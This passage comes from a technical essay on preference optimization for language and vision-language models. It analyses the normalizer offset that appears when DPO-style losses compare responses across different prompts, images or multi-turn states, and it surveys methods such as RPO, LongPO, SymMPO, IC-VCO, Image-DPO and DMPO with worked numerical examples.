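Researchers disagree about whether c is a constant. Liu and colleagues treat it as one because Z depends on the reward and the reference policy, not on the parameters being trained. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that the normalizer depends on the policy because DPO's reward is implicit. Liu and colleagues are right if judges have a fixed reward. The reward can also be defined as the trained policy's own implicit reward, which makes every normalizer 1 and the offset zero. This choice is harmless for comparisons within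 one prompt, because adding a constant to all of the prompt's rewards changes neither the preferences nor π*. Preferences across prompts do depend on such constants, so there the choice becomes an assumption about the judges.

### Two prompts that the loss cannot fit

The first prompt is the three-response example, with β = 1, rewards of ln 2, 0 and 0, and Z = 1.5. The second prompt has the same reference policy (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) but a reward of zero for every response, so Z = 1 and the intended policy is the reference policy. The offset is ln 1.5 = 0.405. Judges compare each response at the first prompt with the same response at the second.

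| Comparison | Preference for the first prompt | Correct margin | Margin without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 2/3 | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| B with B | 1/2 | −0.405 | 0 |
| C with C | 1/2 | −0.405 | 0 |

The correct margin for B is negative because π* lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.2 at the first prompt and leaves it at 0.3 at the second. Judges are indifferent between B at the first prompt and B at the second, so the uncorrected loss favors giving B the same probability at both prompts.

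No pair of policies with a positive probability for A can meet all three uncorrected requirements. Let q be the probability of A at the second prompt. At the first prompt, A must then have probability 2q, and B and C must have the same probabilities as at the second prompt, which add up to 1 − q. The total at the first prompt is 1 + q, which equals 1 only if q = 0. With the correct margins, the probability of A at the first prompt is 4/3 of its value at the second, and the probabilities of B and C are 2/3 of theirs. These sum to 1 if q = 1/2, which is the right value.

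If these comparisons were the only data, the uncorrected loss could therefore approach its lowest value as the probability of A, the best response, shrank toward zero at both prompts. J at the first prompt would fall to −0.69, compared with 0.347 for the reference policy.

Comparisons inside each prompt keep A from vanishing, and training then has to compromise. Suppose such comparisons have already fixed the second prompt's policy at its correct values. The uncorrected loss then asks for the unattainable probabilities of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 at the first prompt. The policy that minimizes the loss depends on how often each comparison occurs:

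| Policy at the first prompt | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy π* | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.405 |
| 50% of comparisons on A, 30% on B, 20% on C | 0.621 | 0.227 | 0.152 | 0.401 |
| 90% of comparisons on A, 6% on B, 4% on C | 0.762 | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.384 |

A ends up too low in one dataset and too high in the other, although the labels in both have their true frequencies.

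The losses in J are small here, but the offset can be arbitrarily large. Adding 5 to every reward at the first prompt leaves π* unchanged but raises the offset to 5.405. The uncorrected loss would then have a target margin of 5.693 on A, although the correct margin is still 0.288. A small β also makes the error worse. At β = 0.1 with the original rewards, π* makes A about twice as likely at the first prompt as at the second. The uncorrected loss has a target ratio of 1,024, which is impossible while A has a probability of one half at the second prompt.

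### Relative Preference Optimization

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RPO, an early method for training on comparisons across prompts. RPO compares every chosen response in a training batch with every rejected one, even when they answer different prompts. This lets developers use prompts that have only a good or only a bad response. The loss for each pair is −log σ(ωh). The weight ω falls exponentially with the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, and the weights for each chosen response sum to one.

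Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the normalizers no longer cancel and give two reasons for ignoring them. They argue that similar prompts should have similar normalizers, and that for dissimilar prompts the small weight ω should shrink the difference. The first reason is plausible, although two questions with similar wording can differ in how well the reference policy answers them. The second reason fails for the minimizer, because ω multiplies both h and c. The exact loss is smallest at h = log( p/(1 − p) )/ω − c and the uncorrected loss at h = log( p/(1 − p) )/ω, so the gap is still c.

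A small ω reduces a pair's effect on the model, but a batch has many such pairs. Suppose that in a batch of eight, at the paper's setting for paired data, the other seven prompts are all unrelated to the first, with a cosine distance of 1. The comparison within the first prompt then has a weight of 0.51, and the comparisons with the other seven have weights of 0.07 each, or 0.49 in total, so nearly half of the initial effect comes from unrelated prompts.

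The paired version of RPO has a safeguard that unpaired data lack and that the paper does not mention. Whenever a batch compares the winner at prompt 1 with the loser at prompt 2, it also compares the winner at prompt 2 with the loser at prompt 1. The offsets of the two comparisons, c and −c, cancel, so the two margins add up to the sum of the ordinary DPO margins for the two prompts. The loss can still divide that sum wrongly between the two comparisons.

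The paper's appendix also mistakenly multiplies the probability ratio by e^Z instead of Z. This makes the offset appear as β times the difference of the normalizers, rather than of their logarithms. In the two-prompt example at β = 0.1, that would be about 51, while the true offset is 0.62.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

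| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26 |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.36 |
| RPO, weight of 0.8 on the same prompt | 69.92 |
| RPO, similarity weights, unpaired data | 75.00 |
| RPO, similarity weights, paired data | 78.52 |

Comparisons across prompts hurt when the prompts are arbitrary and help when they are similar, as they would if the offset were important. The evidence is weak, though. Each figure rests on 256 prompts and has a standard error of almost three points. The weights also act as a change in β, and equal weights in a batch of eight divide β by eight. No judge compared responses across prompts. RPO assumes that a chosen response always beats a rejected one, but a good answer to a hard question may deserve a lower reward than a flawed answer to an easy one. Yin and colleagues list the assumption that Z(x) is constant among the method's limitations and suggest modeling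 Z(x) with a neural network.

### Short and long versions of a document

Methods that train models to use long documents also involve two contexts, but this does not always leave an offset. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that handles short texts well. The model answers a question once with the relevant chunk of a document and once with the whole document. The first answer becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

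The loss then compares both answers under the long input x_L. The short input x_S enters only through the reference policy, which is the original model's distribution given the chunk. The normalizer is

Z(x_L, x_S) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x_S) exp( r(x_L, y)/β ).

The normalizer is the same for both answers and cancels exactly. LongPO instead changes the intended policy to one proportional to π_ref(y|x_S)·exp( r(x_L, y)/β ). This is a sensible target if the original model is unreliable on long inputs, because the KL penalty ties the new policy to the model's good behavior on the short input x_S.

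With one question per document, the normalizer cancels exactly. Chen and colleagues train with up to four questions per document, and their loss, as printed, adds the answers' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Each question has its own normalizer, so the derivation does not cover this sum. Multiplying the probabilities instead would preserve the cancellation, because the chosen and rejected sides would contain the same normalizers.

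Training Mistral-7B with LongPO raised its average on ∞Bench, a set of tasks with more than 100,000 tokens of input, from 13.82 to 39.27. Training with DPO on the same data raised it to 25.56. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same under LongPO, at 59.15 before training and 59.99 after. The comparison with DPO tests the change of reference policy, not the offset.

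Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, do compare one response across two contexts. They run ordinary preference optimization on the short inputs and add a term that pulls together the rewards of the chosen response given the short and the long input. For DPO the term penalizes

| β log π(y_w|x_short) − β log π(y_w|x_long) |,

which omits both the normalizers and the reference policy. Sun and colleagues omit the reference policy because it is constant and plays no part in differentiation. That reasoning fails inside an absolute value, where a constant moves the minimum. LongPO's choice of reference policy offers a better justification. If the model's distribution given the short input is the reference for both contexts, and the rewards are the same in both, then the normalizers are also equal. The intended policy then gives every response the same probability in both contexts, which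 is what the term asks for.

### One response under two images

The offset has drawn most attention in work on vision-language models, which read images as well as text and often describe things that an image does not contain. Ordinary DPO compares two responses under one image, so a model can learn to prefer the right one from the text alone. Image-contrast losses such as mDPO (2024) compare the same response under the original image and under an altered image, for example a crop. S-VCO (2025) pairs each of two images with its own correct response and trains the model to make each response more likely under its own image than under the other.

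Both methods drop the offset, which Deng and colleagues describe as an uncontrollable shift of the decision boundary that differs from sample to sample.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several altered images at once. It starts from the Plackett-Luce model for several responses to one prompt, where the normalizer cancels, and then replaces the responses with images. The loss sums a term exp(a_i) over the negative images, where a_i is the response's implicit reward under negative image m_i minus its implicit reward under the original image m. The exact loss would multiply each term by ( Z(m_i, x)/Z(m, x) )^β. Leaving these factors out changes both the total weight on the negative images in the gradient and how that weight is divided among them. The exact gradient would put more weight on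 images with large normalizers.

Their method, MISP-DPO, nevertheless beat DPO on all three models they trained. The figures are average percentage improvements over the untrained model across five benchmarks:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on responses only | +21.13 | +3.85 | +13.12 |
| mDPO, one altered image | +0.22 | −1.16 | +10.51 |
| Three random images | +22.23 | −0.36 | +8.57 |
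| MISP-DPO, three selected images | +30.09 | +5.35 | +19.89 |

All three image-contrast methods drop the offset, but one scores best in every column and the other two are mostly worse than DPO. The choice of images evidently matters a great deal. Training settings also differed, with mDPO keeping its original β of 0.1 and MISP-DPO using 0.5.

### Two ways to remove the offset

Both repairs compare two responses under a shared context. The algebra for the first involves two images, m and m′, and two responses, y and y′. Take the reward difference between the responses under each image and subtract one from the other:

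[ r(m, y) − r(m, y′) ] − [ r(m′, y) − r(m′, y′) ].

Each bracket contains only one image, so its normalizer cancels, and the expression equals the same combination of implicit rewards. In the two-prompt example with responses A and B, the rewards give (0.693 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 0.693, and the implicit rewards at π* give (0.288 + 0.405) − (0 − 0) = 0.693.

Grouping the four terms by response gives

[ r(m, y) − r(m′, y) ] − [ r(m, y′) − r(m′, y′) ].

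Each bracket is now an image contrast with offset c, and subtracting one from the other removes c. S-VCO's two margins sum to this expression, so their sum is correct even though each margin alone is wrong. Because S-VCO passes each margin through its own logistic function, the errors do not cancel in the loss. A single logistic loss on the sum would contain no normalizer. This loss would model a judge who sees both images and decides whether the responses match them better as given or swapped.

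Liu and colleagues' method, SymMPO, groups the terms by image. It trains the model to prefer y to y′ under m, and y′ to y under m′. Both are ordinary DPO comparisons, so the normalizer cancels exactly. For m′ they choose the most similar image in the dataset, which makes the two correct responses hard to tell apart. A further term, with a weight of only 0.0001, penalizes differences between the two margins. DPO's derivation doesn't require equal margins, since a judge's preference may be stronger under one image than under the other.

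On the same training data, SymMPO did better than mDPO on nearly every measure and better than DPO on most:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, overall accuracy | 40.21 | 42.78 | 44.28 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

On Object-HalBench, which tests detailed image descriptions, both performed clearly worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, which relied on captions that miss fine detail. The comparison with mDPO does not isolate the offset's effect, because SymMPO also adds a correct response for each altered image.

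Deng and colleagues put both images into one prompt and add an instruction to respond based on the first or the second. Another model produces the contrasting image by editing one detail of the original. Their method, IC-VCO, compares y with y′ under this shared prompt, so the normalizer cancels and the model still receives both images. The cancellation applies to a policy for two-image prompts, but users normally supply one image, so IC-VCO also runs DPO on single images. It also trains the single-image predictions to follow the two-image predictions where those are correct and more confident.

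### What the offset costs in practice

Nobody has compared an image-contrast loss with the same loss plus the exact offset, because computing the offset would require both normalizers. The closest controlled test is by Deng and colleagues, who compared DPO with a version that contrasts images and omits the offset. The image-contrast version scored 1.97 points lower with synthetic contrasting images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. They also regrouped IC-VCO's two-image comparisons so that one response was compared with itself under the two instructions. This reintroduced an offset and also lowered the score, but by less.

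The ordering fits the theory. On a measure of image similarity, edited images scored 94.72 against their originals and synthetic ones 72.88, so the normalizers should differ more for the synthetic images. The two-image contexts differ only in a short instruction, so they should have the smallest offset. But the ordering could also arise because an image-contrast loss rewards a model for detecting any difference between the images, and synthetic images often differ from the originals in overall style. DPO on responses doesn't reward this. The test therefore changes both the offset and what the model can learn from the comparison, so the 1.97 points don't measure the offset alone.

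Liu and colleagues' tests with different kinds of altered images also leave the question open. SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind except completely black images. A black image has so little in common with the original that one would expect a large offset, yet mDPO, which doesn't correct for the offset, did better. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that SymMPO, unlike mDPO, needs a correct response for the altered image, and a black image has no meaningful one.

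A broader comparison by Deng and colleagues shows the average score on five benchmarks for two models, with each kind of contrasting image:

| Method | Offset | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | Dropped | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
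| S-VCO | Dropped | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | None | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | None | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The untrained models scored 59.14 and 62.46. IC-VCO scored highest in every column, but removing the offset is unlikely to be the main reason. SymMPO also has no offset, and it scored within 0.2 points of mDPO in all four comparisons, ahead in two and behind in two. However, Deng and colleagues left out one of SymMPO's DPO terms because it needs extra rejected responses.

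### Why uncorrected losses still raise scores

In this comparison, both methods that drop the offset c beat DPO in every column, partly because of how the images are labeled. Developers always label the original image the winner, without asking judges to compare the images. As with any pair that has only one label, the best margin is then infinite with or without c, so c has no finite target to shift and only changes how strongly each comparison affects training. As the margin grows, the ratio of the exact weight to the uncorrected one approaches e^(−c), so dropping c works like reweighting the training examples. If training stops once the weights are small, the margins are off by about c but usually have the right sign. The error would be more serious if the labels reflected true frequencies, as in the two-prompt example.

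Also, the benchmarks count hallucinations and wrong answers about images rather than measuring distance from π*. A loss that makes the model use the image can improve these scores even if its minimizer is biased, and DPO on responses does little to encourage this use.

Finally, much of the improvement comes from other parts of these losses. mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO all include an anchor, a term that keeps the correct response from becoming less likely than it was under the reference policy. Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered its average from 63.35 to 61.15, more than removing any other component did. In SymMPO, accuracy on AMBER fell from 82.6 to 79.5 without the anchor, but only to 81.7 without the symmetric comparisons that remove the offset. The anchor applies a logistic loss to the implicit reward of one response. The true reward also contains β log Z, so the anchor drops an entire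 normalizer, even in the methods designed to follow DPO's derivation.

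## Assuming that one normalizer is larger than the other

A developer who cannot compute the normalizer offset c might still assume its sign. If the preferred item always comes from the context with the larger normalizer, c is never negative, and dropping it gives an upper bound on the exact loss. However, the bound holds only when the preferred item comes from that context, and the policy that minimizes it differs from the one that minimizes the exact loss.

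### The bound and the opposite label

Let h again be the first item's implicit reward minus the second's, and suppose that c = β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) ≥ 0. If the first item wins, the proof takes two lines:

h + c ≥ h, so σ(h + c) ≥ σ(h),

and therefore −log σ(h + c) ≤ −log σ(h).

The left side is the exact loss, and the right side is the simplified loss, which omits the offset. They differ by at most c, and the difference shrinks to zero as h grows.

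If the second item wins, both margins change sign. Now −h − c ≤ −h, so

−log σ(−h − c) ≥ −log σ(−h),

and the simplified loss is a lower bound. Take the offset of 0.405 from the earlier two-prompt example and a margin of h = 0. The simplified loss is 0.693 for either label, but the exact loss is 0.511 if the first item wins and 0.916 if the second wins.

Applying the assumption to whichever item won does not help, because a context's normalizer does not depend on the label. If judges sometimes prefer the first item and sometimes the second, the assumption requires both c ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0, so c must be zero. Some methods have this problem even without noisy labels. S-VCO compares each pair of images in both directions, so the assumption can hold for both comparisons only if the two images have equal normalizers. The paired version of RPO also compares prompts in both directions, so all the prompts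 in a batch would need the same normalizer.

Noise also breaks the bound on average. If judges prefer the first item with probability p, the expected simplified loss minus the expected exact loss is

log( (1 + e^(−h)) / (1 + e^(−h−c)) ) − (1 − p)c.

The first term falls from c toward zero as h rises, so for any p below 1 and any positive c, the difference becomes negative once h is large enough. With p = 2/3 and c = 0.405, this happens at h = 0.49. Training on the simplified loss pushes h toward 0.69, where the expected simplified loss is 0.637 and the expected exact loss is 0.654.

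If p is between 0 and 1 and c is positive, the bound fails at the simplified loss's minimum. Both expected losses have the same lowest value but reach it at different margins, so the exact loss is higher than the simplified loss where the simplified loss is lowest. If every label favors the first context, the bound holds, but neither loss reaches a minimum at any finite margin.

### A bound with a different minimizer

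Δr is the first item's reward minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dropping the offset c changes the target margin from Δr − c to Δr. When c is positive, the simplified loss therefore makes the first response too likely relative to the second, by a factor of exp(c/β) = Z(x₁)/Z(x₂).

If Δr lies between 0 and c, the simplified loss moves the policy the wrong way. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0 at the first prompt and all zero at the second. With β = 1 and the usual reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the normalizers are 11.06 and 1, so c = 2.40. Judges prefer B at the first prompt to B at the second 73% of the time, because its reward is higher by 1. But at the first prompt, π* lowers the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.074 because A is a much better answer.

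If the second prompt's policy is already correct, the simplified loss instead pushes B's probability at the first prompt toward 0.815. When A and C split the remaining probability in their reference proportions, J at that prompt is 0.64, compared with 1.80 for the reference policy and 2.40 for π*. The same can happen with images. A vague caption may fit the original image better than it fits an altered image, while a detailed caption fits the original even better. π* can then make the vague caption less likely under the original image, while an image-contrast loss makes it more likely.

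At the simplified loss's minimum, σ(h) still equals the true preference probability. The calibration argument of Wills and colleagues carries over because it concerns predictors of labels and does not need the two items to share a context. But the intended policy, π*, no longer does better on their contextual preference accuracy, which scores the sign of h. In comparisons of B across the two prompts, π* has an accuracy of 0.27 and the simplified loss's minimizer has 0.73, so a developer who chose between them by this measure would pick the wrong policy. Scoring the sign of h + c would correct the measure, but that requires the offset c.

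### When the order can be known

Since β log Z is the highest value of J that any policy can reach, simple limits on it follow. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its J equals its mean reward. No policy can have a J above the largest reward. Hence

mean reward under π_ref ≤ β log Z ≤ maximum reward.

The offset c is therefore at least the first context's mean reward minus the second's maximum, and at most the first's maximum minus the second's mean. In the example with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, these limits are 1.8 and 3. Because Δr is only 1, which is below the lower limit, we can tell without calculating Z that the simplified loss moves B the wrong way.

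The first context's normalizer is certain to be at least as large as the second's if the mean reward in the first context is at least the maximum reward in the second. This condition is hard to meet because an altered image usually has good responses too, and one of them may well have a higher reward than the reference policy's average reward on the original image.

Stochastic dominance is another sufficient condition. It holds if, for every threshold t, the reference policy is at least as likely to reach a reward of t in the first context as in the second. The average of any increasing function of the reward is then at least as high in the first context. Z is the average of exp(r/β), which increases with r, so the first normalizer is at least as large for every β. Dominance is not necessary. Rewards of 0 and 4 with equal probability give a larger normalizer than a constant reward of 1 at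 every β, although the constant reward is more likely to reach a threshold of 1. The condition on the mean and the maximum covers this case because the variable reward's mean of 2 exceeds the constant reward of 1.

A context with a lower mean reward can have the larger normalizer. Suppose that every response in one context has a reward of 1, while responses in a second context have a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for a mean of 0.9. At β = 1, Z is 2.72 in the first context and 6.73 in the second. At β = 20, the first context has the larger normalizer, 1.051 compared with 1.049. The table gives β log Z for both contexts.

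| β | Constant reward | Variable reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 9.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A large β brings β log Z close to the mean reward, and a small β brings it close to the maximum. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, rare responses can determine which normalizer is larger. If the reward of 3 had a probability of one in a million, the variable context would have a mean reward of 0.000003, but its β log Z would be 1.62, still above the other context's 1. A developer who sampled a thousand responses from each context would almost certainly see only rewards of 0 in the variable context and 1 in the other, and would wrongly conclude that the variable context has the smaller normalizer.

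Ordinary preference data cannot show which normalizer is larger either. Comparisons within a context do not reveal the overall level of its rewards, and adding a constant to those rewards can change the sign of c. Only comparisons across contexts, or rewards on a common scale, provide information about the order. A developer whose reward model is good enough to establish the order reliably could often estimate c itself and include it in the loss.

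### Related assumptions in published methods

The closest published arguments do not rely on an order between the normalizers. Yin and colleagues assume that similar prompts have nearly equal normalizers. This is more useful than an order because an offset of size at most ε changes both the target margin and the loss by at most ε, whichever item wins. In their appendix, they also discuss the case Z(xᵢ) < Z(xⱼ), which they interpret as the reference policy performing better on xⱼ. They support both the assumption and this interpretation by argument, without measuring normalizers. Liu and colleagues similarly interpret the offset between two images as a gap in the overall quality of the reference policy's responses. This interpretation does not always hold, because in the example with constant and variable rewards at β = 1, the context where the reference policy does worse on average has the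 larger normalizer.

An upper bound does appear in work on paired images, but it has a different basis. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, introduced Image-DPO, which compares an answer under an original image with the same answer under a blurred, pixelated or edited version. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−log σ(h + c) ≤ −½ log σ(2h) − ½ log σ(2c).

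This holds whatever the sign of c. It also holds for the opposite label once h and c change sign, so noisy labels do not invalidate it. The last term does not depend on the policy, so it does not affect training.

Luo and colleagues state that the exact loss is at most −log σ(2h), omitting the second term and the factor of one half. For a single comparison, this is true only if h ≤ c. With c = 0.405 and h = 1, the exact loss is 0.219, which exceeds their bound of 0.127 but not the full Jensen bound of 0.247. They also call the result a bound on the RLHF objective, but their proof is about the comparison loss derived from that objective.

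Even the valid bound has the wrong minimum. It is smallest at h = Δr/2, which is correct only if c happens to equal Δr/2. The table compares the target margins:

| Δr | c | Exact loss | Offset dropped | Jensen bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | −1.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row has no offset to remove, and the Jensen bound still halves the margin. In practice, developers set the doubled β themselves as a coefficient, so Image-DPO amounts to an image-contrast loss with the offset dropped.

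For Image-DPO's data, whether one normalizer is plausibly larger than the other depends on how the image was corrupted. Blurring hides detail, so the reference policy probably makes more mistakes, which favors a larger normalizer for the original image. But judges might also give a high reward to the answer that the image is too blurred to tell. Replacing one object with another leaves the image just as clear, so neither normalizer has an obvious reason to be larger. Luo and colleagues report that Image-DPO outperformed other self-improvement methods on ViLP, their benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. The text of each question suggests an answer that is wrong for two of its images. The result is evidence that the training makes models use images more, but it does not test the bound.

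*TGDPO* (2025), which adds token-level rewards to DPO, makes a stronger claim about normalizers. Its preference probability includes a term that depends on normalizers and that developers cannot compute. According to a theorem in the paper, dropping this term preserves the maxima and the directions of ascent. For a single comparison with a fixed label, this holds because σ is increasing, whichever normalizer is larger. The result does not extend to a loss averaged over conflicting labels, where dropping the term moves the minimum.

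Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, add context by showing the model the competing response while it learns to write each one. The two sides then have different normalizers, Z(x, y_l) for the preferred response and Z(x, y_w) for the rejected one. The derivation removes them through an assumption about judges:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( 2( r(x, y, y′) − β log Z(x, y′) ) ).

The expression inside the inner brackets is the implicit reward, so no offset remains. The assumption is restrictive, although the paper calls it mild because the reward function can take any form. For each y′, the values of exp(implicit reward/β), weighted by the reference probabilities, must sum to one. Unless all the implicit rewards are zero, some must therefore be positive, which means that some response beats y′. No response can be best unless it ties with all the others, so the assumption excludes every Bradley-Terry model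 with unequal rewards. InSPO improved win rates for several methods related to DPO, but those gains do not test the assumption, because the deployed model is no longer given a competing response.

When both responses answer the same prompt, adding a safety constraint does not require assuming that one normalizer is larger than the other. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts λ times the response's safety cost from the reward r(x, y). This changes the normalizer, but both responses still share it, so it cancels. The original judges usually did not apply this combined reward, so the method relabels the pairs using fitted reward and cost models.

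### Offsets and deliberate margins

When the first item wins, dropping a positive offset c resembles deliberately requiring an extra margin of c. The exact margin is t = h + c, so the simplified loss −log σ(h) equals −log σ(t − c). Losses with a deliberate margin m have the form −log σ(h − m), where h is now measured in favor of the recorded winner. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a loss of this form with a separate m for each comparison.

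A deliberate margin always counts against the recorded winner, while an offset is fixed by the context, regardless of which item wins. The loss with a deliberate margin is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary logistic loss for both labels, even with noise. Noise also reduces the margin's effect on the minimizer. If judges are evenly split, a margin of 1 leaves the target at zero, whereas dropping an offset of 1 shifts the target by 1.

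Bounds for deliberate margins can also be useful. The adaptive-margin paper proves that its average loss, divided by log 2, is at least the average ramp loss. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and falls linearly to zero as the margin grows to m. A low training loss therefore guarantees few ranking errors, and the policy doesn't need to match π* to achieve this.

A deliberate margin need not be derived, either. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which reverses any label favoring an unsafe response over a safe one and adds a margin when exactly one of the two responses is safe. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic. Like a dropped offset, it moves the minimizer, but developers choose its size, know which pairs it affects and can set it to zero to compare results. Testing a dropped offset the same way would require adding c back, and therefore knowing the ratio of the two normalizers.

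## Multi-turn tasks and normalizers that change at each step

The earlier sections covered models that write one response and stop. An agent acts, for example by calling a tool, reads the environment's reply and acts again. Each reply changes the context for the next action, so a trajectory passes through many states, each with its own normalizer. Two trajectories from the same prompt may share only the first state. Whether the later normalizers cancel depends mainly on how predictable the environment is.

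### A normalizer for every state

Let the state s be the prompt plus everything that has happened since, and suppose developers apply the KL penalty at every turn with weight β. The optimal value V(s) is the highest expected reward, net of penalties, that a policy can still obtain from s. Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected value of the next state. Working backwards from the last turn, every turn becomes the single-response problem with Q in place of the reward:

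Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

V(s) = β log Z(s),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s).

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this recursion for models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The normalizer of a state is therefore exp(V(s)/β), which is large in states from which the task can still go well.

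In a two-step example, an agent can either answer a question from memory, which ends the task with reward 0, or search for a page. The search always finds a useful page, and the agent then writes either a thorough answer with reward ln 7 ≈ 1.946 or a brief one with reward 0. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks either option with equal probability at each step, the state after the search has Z = (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and V = ln 4. The starting state has Z = (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The intended policy searches with probability 0.8 and then writes the thorough answer with probability 0.875.

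### Why the values cancel in a deterministic environment

If action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, the implicit reward of one turn is

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When we add this up over a trajectory, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the last action is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus V of the starting state. Two trajectories from the same prompt have the same starting value, which cancels when we subtract one sum from the other.

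The difference in total implicit reward between two responses equals their difference in reward, even when they take different numbers of turns. In the example, searching and then answering thoroughly has implicit rewards of 0.470 and 0.560, while answering from memory has a single implicit reward of −0.916. The totals differ by 1.946, which is also the difference in reward.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for tokens. Each token is an action, and transitions are deterministic because the environment only appends the token to the text. Ordinary DPO thus already involves one normalizer per token, and all of them cancel, even between responses of different lengths. But the implicit reward of a single token or turn is not the reward earned at that step. The search, for example, earns no reward at its turn but has an implicit reward of 0.470 because it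 leads to a better state.

### What random replies and discounting leave behind

Now suppose the search finds a useful page only half the time. Otherwise it returns an empty page, and the agent can only admit that it doesn't know, for a reward of 0. Q for searching falls to half of ln 4, or ln 2, so the starting state has Z = 1.5 and π* searches with probability 2/3. The decomposition that Xiong and colleagues derive now has an extra term:

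total reward = sum of implicit rewards + V(start) + C.

C measures how lucky the environment's replies were. It sums, over the turns, the value of the state after each reply minus the value expected before that reply.

| Trajectory | Reward | Implicit reward at π* | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0 | −0.405 | 0 |
| Search, useful page, thorough answer | 1.946 | 0.847 | 0.693 |
| Search, useful page, brief answer | 0 | −1.099 | 0.693 |
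| Search, empty page | 0 | 0.288 | −0.693 |

A loss that omits C treats luck in the search results as an effect of the agent's actions. The correct odds of searching are two to one. Comparing memory trajectories with useful-page trajectories pushes the odds toward four to one, as if searches never failed, while comparing them with empty-page trajectories pushes the odds toward one to one. If both trajectories in each pair come independently from the reference policy, the loss is lowest when the agent searches 61% of the time and then answers thoroughly 75% of the time, instead of the correct 67% and 87.5%. The objective J is 0.382 at this minimum, compared with 0.405 at π* and 0.243 at the reference policy.

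C averages zero over the environment's replies, but the bias remains because the logistic loss is not linear and winning trajectories tend to be those with lucky replies. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of V at each reply. Randomness in the replies therefore causes little bias when it barely changes V.

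Discounting leaves a remainder if the loss and the objective weight the turns differently. Suppose the search always works, but the objective multiplies rewards and penalties at the second turn by γ = 0.9. The implicit rewards of the thorough-answer and memory trajectories then differ by 1.807, while the undiscounted rewards differ by 1.946. The gap of 0.139 is (1 − γ) times the value of the state after the search. The values telescope again if the loss discounts the log-ratios by γ per turn and the judges discount rewards the same way.

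### Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization

In deterministic environments without discounting, the telescoping sum shows that a state-dependent normalizer can cancel over several turns under an ordinary KL penalty. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* starts from the claim that it cannot. The paper's loss, DMPO, changes both the penalty and the preference model.

The new penalty concerns the occupancy measure d(s, a), the discounted share of turns that the agent spends in state s taking action a. DMPO penalizes the KL divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's, and gives the optimum as

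d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z.

This is one distribution over all pairs of states and actions, so it has only one normalizer. To cancel it between trajectories of different lengths, DMPO divides each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights. The result is a DPO loss in which turn t of a trajectory with T turns, counting from zero, has weight

φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

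For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As γ approaches 1, they approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the loss differs from the ordinary trajectory loss even without discounting.

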